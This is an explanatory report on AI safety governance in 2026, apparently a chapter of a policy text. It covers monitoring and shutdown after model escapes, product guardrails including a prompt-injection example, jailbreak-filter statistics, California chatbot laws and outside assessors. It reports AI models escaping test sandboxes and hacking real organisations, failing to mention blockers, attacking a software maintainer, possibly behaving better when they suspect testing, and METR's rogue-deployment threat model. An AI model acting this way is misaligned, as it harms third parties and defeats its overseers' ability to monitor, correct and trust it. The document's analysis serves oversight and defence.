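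Monitoring has the best record, since it worked during a real escape as well as in a replay. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes pausing staff access to an in-house model after failures that pre-deployment tests had missed. OpenAI then replayed a small set of past cases with new monitoring, which caught considerably more of the misaligned actions and missed only ones that OpenAI judged minor. All this evidence is limited because nobody can count the escapes that neither a monitor nor a person detects.

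The 30-minute rule has not yet been shown to work. It applies only to the most severe alerts, and public accounts do not make clear how OpenAI classified the September 20 alert. If the alert was in that category, staff missed the deadline by about two hours; if it was not, the rule is too narrow, because it does not cover a model reaching the internet from a sealed test.

The new shutdown system is meant to address what went wrong in September. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central tool that tracks research workloads and halts a model's output within 35 seconds of someone deciding to stop it. The tool is built to halt the output if the tool itself goes down, too. EconoTimes reports another change, an automatic pause whenever a frontier research model reaches the internet, which may be more important because it does not depend on a person's judgment. OpenAI has announced both measures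 but has not described either of them stopping a real escape.

Isolation has also become stricter. In October, Campbell (2026) reported the new policy in *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*. OpenAI now has teams of its own models try to break through the barriers, though it does not claim that the barriers are impossible to breach.

Experts disagree about how much to expect from better isolation. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, who used to audit high-risk systems such as those in nuclear plants, told Booth that the July environment was never truly sealed because the models could connect to a service for downloading software. Nuclear plants often physically disconnect their high-risk systems from the internet. The OpenAI employee was more pessimistic and said the company could not patch every route a creative AI might find. Khlaaf's point is a strong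 argument for isolating models much more thoroughly than OpenAI did in July. If the employee is also right, even a well-sealed environment needs a monitor and a fast way to stop the run.

The pauses show that OpenAI's leaders will accept costly delays after an incident. They also held back GPT-6.1 Astra when the model needed more time to meet safety standards. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which OpenAI published on September 28, argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It described full safety cases, the evidence-based arguments about risk used in aviation and nuclear power, as something the company was still working towards.

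The harder test of authority comes earlier, when an on-call engineer sees something odd in an expensive run and cannot yet tell whether it matters. OpenAI's promises on this point are voluntary. But California sued the company in November over escapes from testing and wants a court to order safeguards.

### Similar incidents at other companies

Sabin reports that in the weeks after the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic and Meta both said their models had hacked real-world systems during tests before release. According to TechSpot, Anthropic's agents escaped a test environment and hacked three organisations. Booth writes that Anthropic had disclosed an earlier escape in April, in which a researcher having lunch in a park received an email from a model that should not have been able to send one. OpenAI has since acknowledged dozens more cases of its own, some of which affected government websites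 in the United States and Australia.

Three developers have reported such events, so the problem is unlikely to be a single badly configured test. Regulators therefore have reason to ask every frontier developer which safeguards it removes for testing and which it keeps. The number of incidents each company reports is a poor guide to which one tests most safely. OpenAI found many of its cases by searching old records after July, so a company with a short list may have had fewer escapes or may have searched less thoroughly.

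## Guardrails built for particular products

Most people use frontier models only through products, such as chatbots and coding agents, that add instructions, tools and limits to the model. A company can test the model thoroughly and still sell a harmful product if it chooses these additions badly.

### One model in four products

Suppose that Juniper, the imaginary model from earlier sections, agrees with its users too readily, a common fault known as sycophancy. *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026), an analysis for California legislators by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, cites a study by Stanford computer scientists in which AI answers endorsed users' deceptive, harmful or illegal behaviour 49 percent more often than human answers did.

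As a general chatbot, Juniper might praise a poor business plan. As a coding agent, it might report that a program works because that is what the engineer hopes to hear. As a companion for teenagers, it might agree with a distressed 15-year-old that there is no point in telling an adult. As a personal agent with a payment card, it might treat a passing remark about Lisbon as an instruction to book a flight.

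The products also expose Juniper to different conditions. The coding agent and the personal agent read files and web pages written by strangers. These may contain prompt injections, which are pieces of text planted to make a model follow an attacker's instructions. The companion has fewer tools but may talk to the same teenager for months, and protections that work in a short exchange can weaken over a long one.

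### The layers a product can add

| Layer | What it takes in | What it does | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Text that the product's designers place before each conversation | Set the model's role and limits | The model loses track of them in a long task, or follows conflicting text from a web page |
| Input and output filters | The user's message, the model's reply, or both | Block text that a classifier scores as dangerous | They miss disguised requests and block innocent ones |
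| Permission checks | An action the model proposes, such as a payment | Allow it, refuse it, or ask a person or a second model | Users approve everything out of habit, or the check omits a risky action |
| Age protections | A stated age, a signal from the user's phone, or an estimate from behaviour | Apply stricter content rules and time limits | Children use adults' accounts, and adults get children's limits |
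| Account limits | The user's identity, history and volume of use | Cap spending or requests, or close the account | The user opens another account |
| Monitoring | Records of conversations and actions | Flags patterns that no single message reveals | The alert comes after the harm, or nobody acts on it |
| Human escalation | A flagged case | Passes it to someone who can intervene, such as a moderator or a crisis line | Help arrives too late, or staff have too many cases to judge carefully |

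Suppose a user asks the personal agent to buy a $40 pair of shoes, and the shop's page contains hidden instructions to buy $900 of gift cards. Juniper's instructions are to buy only what the user requested, but the hidden text might override them. A filter might catch the injection, but it might miss it if the attacker has worded it in a new way. Requiring the user to confirm any payment above $100 should then stop the purchase, unless the user taps "approve" without reading. A daily limit of $200 would block the purchase even if the user approved it.

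The daily limit is the most dependable protection in this example because ordinary payment software enforces it, and text on a web page cannot override that software. It is also the crudest, since it would block a legitimate $900 purchase. Products therefore tend to need both fixed limits to prevent the worst outcomes and more flexible checks for less serious ones. A companion app can cap a teenager's hours, but it has fewer places for fixed limits because no simple number separates a supportive reply from a harmful one.

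OpenAI says business administrators can restrict GPT-6 Astra to approved websites and desktop applications and can control uploads and downloads. OpenAI also trained the model to refuse a wider range of requests that could serve both harmless and harmful purposes when they come from users it has flagged as potentially high risk, so the same question can get a different answer depending on the user's account history. The company monitors all customer use in which Astra operates tools, at what it calls "significant compute cost".

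### Why a model's test results may not describe the product

When OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol in November 2026, it found that in two tests they were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to fail to mention obstacles to their work, such as a missing file. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, instructions added in Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduced these omissions. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers the problem in a section titled "Blocker Deception".

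The models' results without those instructions overstate the problem for Codex users. But suppose a small company builds a bookkeeping agent on the same model. Unless the company writes similar instructions, its agent may fail to find an invoice, estimate the amount and never mention the estimate. The company's customers would then face the higher rate of omissions. When OpenAI compared production and test safeguards after the Hugging Face incident, it also found that a product's instructions and software could greatly change a model's behaviour.

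The Codex result is encouraging because a company can add instructions in a day at little expense. However, the underlying tendency remains in the model and could reappear in a task the company did not anticipate.

A benchmark can also test a different product from the one someone is choosing. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra caused unintended outcomes 89 percent less often than GPT-5.6 Sol on an internal test of computer use. The test used business scenarios with risks such as exposing confidential information or deleting data, and results improved further when OpenAI added confirmation steps and automated review. These figures are useful to a company choosing an office agent, but not to a parent choosing a companion app. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) comes closer to what the parent needs in its separate sections on answers to users under 18 and on mental health conversations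 with simulated users, though even a perfect score there would not show whether the app had recognised that its user was 15.

### A cyber test with the safeguards off

The setup of a capability evaluation deliberately differs from that of a released product. On December 1, 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*. Both models took over a simulated company network without help in every run they completed. The network was hardened and had no deliberately planted way in. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was $168.

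AISI ran the test with the models' safeguards off, so the result doesn't show that a subscriber could break into a company for $168. A subscriber would have to get past refusals and filters, and might lose the account while trying. The simulated company was also an unrealistic target, because it had no staff defending it and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start.

AISI drew the same distinction when it tested an earlier model, GPT-5.5. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that the institute stressed that its tests did not necessarily reflect what ordinary users could get from the model, and that it evaluated the model's cyber safeguards separately.

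The December result still matters for judging the product because it shows how much depends on the safeguards. Anyone who defeats GPT-6.2 Astra's filters, or steals a copy without them, gains a great deal.

### What a filter prevents and what it costs

An evaluation of a safeguard should report how much misuse it stops, how many legitimate requests it blocks and how much computing it uses. A company can improve any one of these figures by making the others worse. For example, a filter that refused every question about chemistry would stop nearly all chemical misuse, but it would also refuse students' legitimate questions.

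*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes two classifiers trained by Anthropic researchers, one to screen users' messages and another to screen the model's replies as it wrote them. The researchers tested them by attacking a version of Claude with 10,000 computer-generated jailbreak prompts. The classifiers cut the share of attacks that succeeded from 86 percent to 4.4 percent, a reduction of about 95 percent. Refusals of ordinary traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points, a change small enough to be due to chance, and running the model took 23.7 percent more computing power.

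At a million harmless conversations a day, an increase of 0.38 percentage points would mean 3,800 more conversations refused. The remaining 4.4 percent also matters because attackers can try again. If each attempt had an independent 4.4 percent chance of success, someone who made 16 attempts would have roughly even odds of succeeding at least once. Filters are therefore more effective when a service also limits repeated attempts, for example by suspending users after three blocked ones.

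Real attackers also learn from their failures, and computer-generated prompts do not capture this learning. When Anthropic invited the public to attack a demonstration version, four participants got through all eight levels of the challenge.

Anthropic's later system, described in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), reduced the computing power required. A lightweight detector monitors the model's internal activity in every conversation and sends only suspicious exchanges to a classifier that needs more computing power. Anthropic reported that the system used one-fortieth of the computing power of a baseline classifier that examined every exchange in full, and that it refused 0.05 percent of production traffic.

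The developer produced these results itself, and they cover requests for dangerous technical knowledge, mainly about weapons. Such requests are fairly easy to define. A companion app would need the same three figures for replies that deepen a teenager's despair. Those replies are much harder to label, because a sentence that comforts one person may harm another.

### Harms too small for frontier laws

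Most product failures fall far below SB 53's thresholds for catastrophic risk, such as $1 billion in damage from one incident. A coding agent that wiped a manufacturer's records might cause $20 million in losses. If personal agents wasted $500 on mistaken purchases for each of 100,000 customers, the total would be $50 million, spread over many separate incidents. Even a much larger total would probably not count, since a mistaken purchase is neither a cyberattack nor a serious crime.

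One teenager's suicide also falls far below the thresholds. Adam Raine, a Californian, died by suicide in 2025 after receiving tips from ChatGPT, according to *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (Lecher, 2026).

The frontier laws also do not cover many of the companies involved. A start-up that builds a companion app on someone else's model has not trained a frontier model, so SB 53 does not apply to it, even if the start-up wrote the instructions and left out the age check.

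### SB 243

California's companion chatbot law, SB 243, took effect in January 2026 and applies to whoever offers the product. *Senate Bill No. 243* (California Legislature, 2025) defines a companion chatbot as an AI system that gives human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs, including by sustaining a relationship over time. The law sets no threshold for computing power or revenue. It exempts bots used only for purposes such as customer service or technical assistance, which should exclude most coding agents. It may well cover general chatbots, since the definition depends on what a system can do, regardless of how its maker advertises it.

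An operator may not let a companion chatbot talk to users unless the operator maintains a protocol for preventing content that encourages suicide or self-harm. The protocol must include referring users to a crisis service if they express suicidal thoughts, and the operator must publish details of it. If a reasonable person might mistake the chatbot for a human, the operator must make clear that it is artificial. The operator must also warn that companion chatbots may not suit some minors.

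From July 2027, operators must report annually to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention, describing their protocols and stating how many crisis referrals they issued in the previous year. The office will publish the data. The number of referrals will be hard to interpret by itself, because an app with many referrals might have more distressed users, a better detector or an oversensitive one. Operators also do not have to estimate how many cases they missed.

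Anyone who suffers an injury because an operator broke the law can sue for an injunction, legal fees and damages of at least $1,000 per violation. A family can therefore sue without waiting for the state to act, which it could not do under SB 53.

### Adam's Law and the 2026 amendments

As first enacted, SB 243 also gave extra protection to users whom the operator *knew* to be minors. This gave operators a reason not to ask about age, because they had fewer duties if they didn't know. In September 2026, Governor Newsom signed SB 1119, known as Adam's Law, which replaces those protections with a longer set. The table compares the original rules for children with the new ones, based on the final text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026).

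| Subject | SB 243 as enacted | SB 1119 |
|---|---|---|
| Who gets the protections | Users the operator knows are minors | Users whom an age check identifies as children, or all users if the operator does not check |
| Long sessions | A reminder to take a break at least every three hours | A default limit of one hour per session and two hours a day, which only a parent can change |
| Content | Reasonable measures against sexual images and against telling minors to engage in sexual conduct | Reasonable measures against a much longer list, including encouraging self-harm, simulating romantic interest and flattering excessively |
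| Work before release | None specific to children | A documented risk assessment and reasonable steps to reduce the risks it identifies |
| Lawsuits over these rules | At least $1,000 per violation | Compensation for actual harm, with no minimum. Public prosecutors can also seek penalties |

When a threat of self-harm is credible and imminent, the statute lets operators choose between notifying a parent whose account is linked to the child's, provided that this does not put the child in serious danger, and giving the child a streamlined connection to a crisis line. Lecher reported a stricter rule, under which operators would have to alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm. If the operator knows that a child has died or seriously self-harmed because of conversations with the chatbot, it must notify a parent if practicable and keep the relevant records for at least three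 years.

The penalties can far exceed SB 53's maximum of $1 million per violation. Prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and up to $15,000 for an intentional one. A negligent violation affecting 100,000 children could therefore cost $500 million.

The changeover may leave a six-month gap in which neither law requires break reminders for children or measures against sexual content. The new duties on content, time limits and risk assessment start on July 1, 2027, but the clause deleting the old protections has no delayed date, so it should take effect on January 1. The general self-harm protocol would still apply during the gap, and companies could keep the old protections voluntarily.

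Other attempts to regulate these products have had mixed success. Hours after signing a chatbot law in 2025, Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, according to Associated Press' *California governor signs laws aimed at protecting kids* (2026). It would have barred companies from offering chatbots to minors unless they could ensure the bots would not engage in sexual conversations or encourage self-harm. CalMatters' *SB 300* (2026) shows that another proposal to amend the companion chatbot rules stalled in August 2026. A separate bill on toys containing companion chatbots, listed in LegiScan's *CA SB867* (2026), became law on the same day as Adam's Law. Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* also lists Utah, New York and Maine among the states that introduced or enacted chatbot bills in 2025.

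### Specific rules or general duties

The best argument for specific rules is that outsiders can check whether companies follow them. A tester can set up a child's account, talk to the chatbot for an hour and see whether it stops. Nobody has to decide whether the company acted reasonably. Specific rules also make it clear to a small operator without a legal department what to build.

Specific rules can also fail to achieve their purpose. An operator complies by showing a break reminder, even if a teenager dismisses it in a second. Specific rules also go out of date. The three-hour reminder became law in October 2025, and the Legislature had voted to replace it by the end of August 2026. This shows that legislators can revise a rule quickly when the subject attracts enough public concern, but they may be slower to revise a rule about something obscure, such as how a coding agent confirms changes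 to a database.

Industry groups made a related complaint about SB 1119, although OpenAI supported the bill. The California Chamber of Commerce's *SB 1119 (Padilla) Companion Chatbots* (2026) called it an important step in the right direction but opposed it unless it was amended. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection reported that by June the chamber's coalition was objecting to "overly prescriptive and burdensome compliance obligations" and a start-up group was arguing that the costs would fall disproportionately on small companies.

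A general duty can cover harms that lawmakers did not list. If a new voice feature made teenagers unusually dependent on a chatbot, a duty to avoid unreasonable risk could apply without a new bill. But its requirements would be as hard for companies to predict as those of the "unreasonable risk" standard in SB 1047, the frontier AI bill that Newsom vetoed. US consumer law already contains a broad duty of this kind, the ban on unfair or deceptive practices that the Federal Trade Commission is using in its probe of AI companies.

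One draft of California's Adam's Law required operators to ensure that a companion chatbot posed no unreasonable risk of certain harms to minors, according to the bill history published by CalMatters (2026). The final version instead requires operators to reduce the risks identified in their own assessments, which gives a careless company a reason to identify few risks.

SB 1119 limits that temptation by requiring evidence. The assessment must summarise the results of any evaluations, cite the public benchmarks the operator consulted and describe any tests the operator ran itself. An operator that used only public benchmarks must justify not running other tests. By 2028, operators must also have tested their safety controls with children and parents to see whether they can find and use them.

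Combining fixed requirements with required testing suits products better than using either alone. Fixed requirements work for protections that are cheap, well understood and visible from outside, such as a crisis referral or a spending limit. For sycophancy or prompt injection, where both the products and the attacks change within months, it is better to require documented tests of the finished product without specifying which tests to use. Neither SB 243 nor SB 1119 does this for an adult's personal agent with a payment card, unless the agent also counts as a companion.

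## Outside testers and auditors

A company that documents its own tests is still judging its own work, which creates a conflict of interest. The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a US digital rights group, says in its explainer *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) that outsiders could reduce this conflict and bring in a wider range of expertise. CDT also warns that evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to know remain notoriously difficult to build.

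### Four kinds of outside assessment

Suppose the developer of Juniper, the imaginary model from earlier sections, invites outsiders in. A testing team might test whether Juniper can plan a cyberattack. An auditor might check whether the developer ran the tests it promised in its safety framework. Assessors embedded in the company might study how staff use Juniper and what its monitors miss. If Juniper escaped from a test, investigators might reconstruct what it did and why.

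| Type | Access needed | Who pays | Who may publish | What the result can show |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing a model | The model itself, ideally with its reasoning visible and its safeguards removable | A government or the tester's donors. Developers often supply free use of the model | The tester, unless its contract lets the developer approve the text | What one version of the model did under the conditions of the test |
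| Auditing compliance | The full safety framework, internal records and staff | Usually the developer | The auditor or the developer, depending on the law | Whether the company kept its promises, but not whether they were good enough |
| Embedding assessors | Unreleased models, internal tools, documents and conversations with staff | Varies. Some assessors refuse payment | The assessor, after the developer's redactions | How safety work operates in practice, within the agreed scope |
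| Investigating an incident | Logs, the models involved and the people who made decisions | Donors, the developer or a government | The investigator, on terms the developer usually sets | What happened and, with less certainty, why |

A test and an audit can give opposite impressions of the same company. If Juniper's developer had promised only that senior managers would discuss any alarming result before release, an auditor could confirm from the meeting minutes that the company complied, while a tester could find that Juniper was highly skilled at hacking hospitals.

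Testing models before release is the most established of these jobs. OpenAI has supported it since the launch of GPT-4, and for GPT-5 it arranged outside assessments of abilities including deception, offensive hacking and planning laboratory work. But testers often received only the final version, shortly before release. Apollo Research, which studies whether models secretly work against their developers, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that such late tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. It adds that many risks depend on both the model and the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use.

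Some assessments combine these jobs. METR sometimes reviews the argument in Anthropic's reports on the risks its models pose. For a 2025 review, Anthropic gave METR existing internal documents, written answers to its questions and interviews with key employees. A reviewer with this access can find gaps in the company's reasoning but relies on the company to describe its systems honestly.

### METR's Frontier Risk Report

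In early 2026 METR tried to assess Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI together, looking at the models they used internally instead of the ones they were about to sell. For the resulting *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model or models, including their raw chains of thought. Each also supplied non-public information about the models' abilities, how staff used and monitored them, and how fast AI was progressing at the company.

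METR investigated whether in-house AI agents could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running on their own without human knowledge or permission. It sorted the evidence into means (what harm the agents could do), motive (whether they might try) and opportunity (whether they could succeed despite the safeguards). It concluded that the agents plausibly had all three for a small rogue deployment, but could not have made one highly robust against efforts to find and stop it. METR expected this to change substantially within months.

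METR first wrote a private report for each company. The companies then decided which non-public facts METR could disclose, and METR wrote the public report. The companies had no right to approve the public report, and METR considers this a meaningful improvement on earlier agreements.

However, any of the companies could still leave without public notice at any point before approving the use of its information. A fifth company could have joined, disliked the preliminary findings and withdrawn without readers learning of it. The companies most likely to leave are those with the most to hide, so the published results may make the industry look safer than it is.

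Companies could also redact or anonymise non-public facts about themselves. METR noted a redaction only when it judged the missing information highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. It admits that its need for good working relationships affected which redactions it challenged, and that it left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. It also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. Supporters of disclosure laws expect outsiders to compare companies and put pressure on the worst, but the report gives outsiders little help in doing so.

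These admissions make the report more credible, because readers can adjust for limits they know about. The report is also good evidence that four competitors will let the same outsiders examine their internal models. But each company could abandon the terms of the examination, so the report offers little evidence of how a company would behave if the findings threatened an important release.

### Assessors inside Anthropic and OpenAI

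Embedded assessment grew quickly after the summer's incidents. In an early exercise at Anthropic, a METR researcher attacked the company's monitoring of its agents. The exercise produced a 26-page report but helped Anthropic much more than it informed the public. METR (2026) explains that Anthropic received the full report, while only some of METR's own staff saw even a redacted version. Anthropic also received records of covert attacks that it could use to improve its monitors.

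In September, Anthropic's chief executive committed the company to giving outsiders ongoing, employee-like access, and Sam Altman of OpenAI promised the same. Anthropic announced in October that a team from METR had started work (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). The six METR staff have company laptops, office space and internal tools roughly equivalent to those of Anthropic's own risk teams, according to a Ukrainian news report that quotes the announcement (Сизов, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, 2026). Anthropic encourages employees to talk to the team as they would to colleagues, and compares the arrangement to the resident examiners whom regulators place in large banks.

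OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed in November with agreements covering Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. The terms of these agreements differ from Anthropic's and from one another. The table compares METR's arrangement at Anthropic with the two OpenAI arrangements that have the clearest terms.

| Subject | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
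|---|---|---|---|
| Team and time | Six people, with ongoing access | Six people for four months | Staff whom OpenAI approves, for six weeks from early December |
| Task | Assess Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices | Assess whether models try to subvert their developer's control, and whether OpenAI would notice | Assess the quality of OpenAI's tests for deception, manipulation and similar behaviour |
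| Access | Roughly that of Anthropic's own risk teams | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring records | A handful of models, selected tests, many past transcripts and safety documents |
| Redactions | Only in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture | Confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information, plus all results on models used only inside OpenAI |
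| Right to explain limits | METR can say whether it thinks a redaction was justified | Apollo can explain how redactions and refusals weaken its conclusions | Transluce can report which access OpenAI refused and whether this affected its conclusions |

The restriction on internal-only models is the most serious one in the table, because outsiders have the least information about these models. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* explains that its staff will examine at least one such model but can publish results only for released ones. If the unreleased model deceived its users far more often than released ones, Transluce could tell the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will receive the unredacted findings, but could not tell the public. Transluce writes that its access is not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access, and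 that it hopes to conduct a fuller assessment in early 2027.

OpenAI also limits how assessors can use what employees tell them. In a statement quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Apollo says it can publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If an engineer mentioned that a monitor was off for a week, Apollo would have to find the gap in the records or ask OpenAI to confirm it. If OpenAI declined, Apollo could report the refusal but not what the engineer had said. This rule protects OpenAI from mistaken gossip but makes employees less useful as sources on anything the company did not record.

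OpenAI's other two arrangements are with METR and Goodfire. According to OpenAI's statement, also quoted by Mowshowitz, METR will look for misaligned behaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run so far, setting its own priorities within the agreed access. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will mainly help OpenAI's researchers monitor and debug training. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's role resembles contract work. Such work could still make models safer, but it does not provide an independent assessment.

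In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), several researchers said the programme fell short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, pointed out that no assessor could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessment exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more staff, and that it expects to work more closely with the assessors.

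The critics are right about the promise. It is harder to predict whether OpenAI's assessments will be less informative than Anthropic's. A team with narrow access that reads thousands of training records may find more than a team with wide access and no clear question. But narrow access works well only when the company and the assessor already know where the problem might be. Access to employees and internal messages is most valuable for finding problems that neither thought to include in the agreement.

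Redactions can undo much of the benefit of broad access. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could accelerate other AI developers. METR was allowed to list the kinds of evidence it could not discuss.

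Anthropic's reason is plausible, since a detailed account of how to automate AI research would help its rivals. But METR reports that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to weigh it. Other experts might have reached a different conclusion from the same evidence, but the redactions prevent them from examining it. Anthropic could redact any non-public information for that assessment, a broader right than the one it described in October. METR's future reports will show how much difference the narrower categories make.

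### Investigating the Hugging Face incident

After the July break-in at Hugging Face, METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, reviewed the conduct of OpenAI's models. Outside investigators are detached from the company's decisions, but they arrive after the event and depend on what the company recorded. Soon after OpenAI disclosed the incident, METR published an outline of the questions that an outside investigation of such behaviour should answer and the access it might need.

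The clearest limit in this case was the scope of the outside investigation. METR and Redwood examined what the models did, but OpenAI itself made the reassuring comparison between test and product safeguards. To establish whether managers were right to restart the tests in early July, investigators would also need internal messages and interviews with the people who made that decision.

The amount of data also limits what outside testers can find. OpenAI's review covered millions of runs. Suppose that 100 runs out of a million contained an attempted break-in, and an outside team had time to read 3,000 chosen at random. The team would have about a 74 percent chance of seeing none of the 100. It could do better by using AI to search every record, but a search works best for behaviour that someone has already thought to describe, and people may not have thought to describe agents leaving each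 other notes on an improvised message board.

Over time, outside investigators can lose access to people as well as records. OpenAI later fired three employees who had worked on safety. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the company's technical contact for the two outside evaluators that investigated the attack, according to NPR. Investigators who return with follow-up questions may find that the person best able to answer them has left. A contract that guarantees access to named documents does not solve this, because much of what matters about an incident is in the memories of the people who handled it.

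An outside finding about such an incident is therefore strongest when it shows that something happened. A transcript of an agent stealing a password is good evidence wherever the investigators found it. A finding that nothing else happened is much weaker, and its strength depends on how many records the investigators saw and how they searched them.

### Audits in Illinois and evaluations in Massachusetts

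All these arrangements depend on the company's consent. Illinois's SB 315 will partly change that from 2028 by requiring large developers to undergo an annual independent audit of their compliance. An auditor could catch a company that skipped a promised test or failed to publish a required result. However, the company still writes its own safety framework, and a vague promise will be easier to satisfy. The audit also adds to the incentive to promise little, because each specific commitment gives the auditor another possible violation to find.

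An amendment Senator Rush offered in July (Massachusetts Senate, 2026) would go further. It would require an annual compliance audit and, at least every 120 days, a separate independent evaluation of how dangerous the developer's models are. An evaluator would have to be engaged within 30 days of each new risk report from the developer.

Suppose Juniper's developer publishes a report concluding that the risk of a catastrophic cyberattack is low. Under the amendment, that report would have to contain enough evidence and reasoning for a reasonable person to reach a similar conclusion. It would also have to cover any in-house model that was materially more capable than the ones on sale. The evaluator would then:

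- assess each type of catastrophic risk independently, taking the safeguards into account;
- assess whether the models can automate AI research, and whether this makes other risks harder to monitor;
- judge whether the company's report is complete, its methods rigorous and its redactions appropriate;
- state whether it disagrees with the company about the level of risk.

The company would have to provide unredacted documents and its most capable models, and answer relevant questions. It could require evaluators to work on its premises and could restrict their notes. The evaluator would publish its report within 30 days of delivering it, with redactions only on grounds the law allows. These requirements would be a large improvement on a voluntary pilot that a company can leave without announcing it. They would also make it much harder for an agreement like Transluce's to keep all findings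 about an in-house model from the public.

The amendment would also bar the outsider from depending on the developer financially, operationally or through its management. The outsider would have to disclose to the Attorney General its funding and any other recent work for the developer. The developer could pay it a market rate if no other source of funding existed, but the payment could not depend on the result.

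Even so, the developer would choose its own assessor. It might pick one with a reputation for leniency, which would give assessors who want repeat business a reason to be lenient. The amendment requires the Attorney General to look into pooled funding and permits a public system for rating assessors on the quality of their past work, and either could help. Letting an official assign the assessor would address the problem more directly, but the amendment does not require it.

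The timetable may also be hard to meet. If five large developers were covered, together they would need at least 15 evaluations and five audits each year. Evaluations could become routine updates of the previous report, done by whoever was available. A longer interval would ease that problem, but a company can change its in-house models substantially in four months. The amendment lets a company divide the work among several specialists, which may be the most realistic way to meet the deadline.

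Under the audit provisions, the developer would send the Attorney General the redacted audit report and keep the full version itself, which could also weaken enforcement. Withholding security details from the public may be necessary, but there is much less reason to withhold them from the official who enforces the law.

### Federal tests with little public reporting

The US government can act on what its tests find, but it tells the public little about the results. Outside assessors usually have the opposite problem. A nonprofit, for example, may be free to publish a worrying result but unable to stop a release.

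The June 2026 executive order called for government access to the most capable models up to 30 days before release. Officials have since intervened against models from both Anthropic and OpenAI, but the administration has not published the framework for the tests.

Government testers can use classified knowledge about weapons or foreign hackers that a company should not see, and they don't need to stay friendly with a developer to pay their staff. Publishing their methods in full might teach attackers what to try, but the government could still disclose which categories of risk it tests for, what standard a model has to meet, and how many models fall short.

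Without that information, outsiders cannot tell whether officials restricted a model because it was dangerous, because the test was poor, or for a reason unrelated to safety. Developers cannot learn from one another's failures, and customers learn little from an approval because they do not know which tests the model passed. Government testers can publish more, as the UK AI Security Institute does in its reports on cyber tests, which state which safeguards were off and how the simulated network differed from a real one.

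### When the outsider's test does the damage

Dangerous tests may be no safer with independent testers than with developers, despite developers' recent escapes. In July 2026 the UK institute ran a cyber test of Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, with internet access on and cyber safeguards off. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute says no harm resulted.

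In October the institute published *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, which describes its replay of the scenario. Telling the model that the target was a real, unrelated person did not reduce the rate of attacks. When researchers asked the model separately, it often described such an attack as harmful. A tester therefore could not have relied on the model's stated values to stop it from attacking people outside the exercise.

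The institute had expertise, public funding and no product to sell, but its test still reached a stranger. Independence removes some motives for ignoring danger, but an independent tester must still isolate its network. An outside tester that switches off a model's safeguards needs the same sandbox, monitor and means of stopping the run as a developer does. It may find these harder to provide because it did not build the model and may not know how the model behaves over long tasks.

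Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replays, but they also said more often that they were being tested. That makes the improvement difficult to interpret. They may have become safer, or they may behave better when they suspect that someone is watching. Testers would need more realistic scenarios to tell the difference, and making a test more realistic without connecting it to the real world is hard.

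Attackers can also target assessors. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole one of its access keys in March and used up a substantial amount of credit on public models. In May, attackers probed its systems and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data through a connection that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes that they obtained no sensitive information in either case. An assessor that works with several developers may hold secrets from all of them, and each new organisation with deep access is another place where those secrets could be stolen. On-site work with company equipment, as at Anthropic and OpenAI, reduces this risk but gives the company more control over the assessor's work.

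### Independence, expertise and false assurance

Much of this system depends on METR, the assessor that has attracted the sharpest criticism. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) writes that METR "is not meaningfully independent, is not sufficiently staffed", and adds that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges argues that accountants with comparable ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit.

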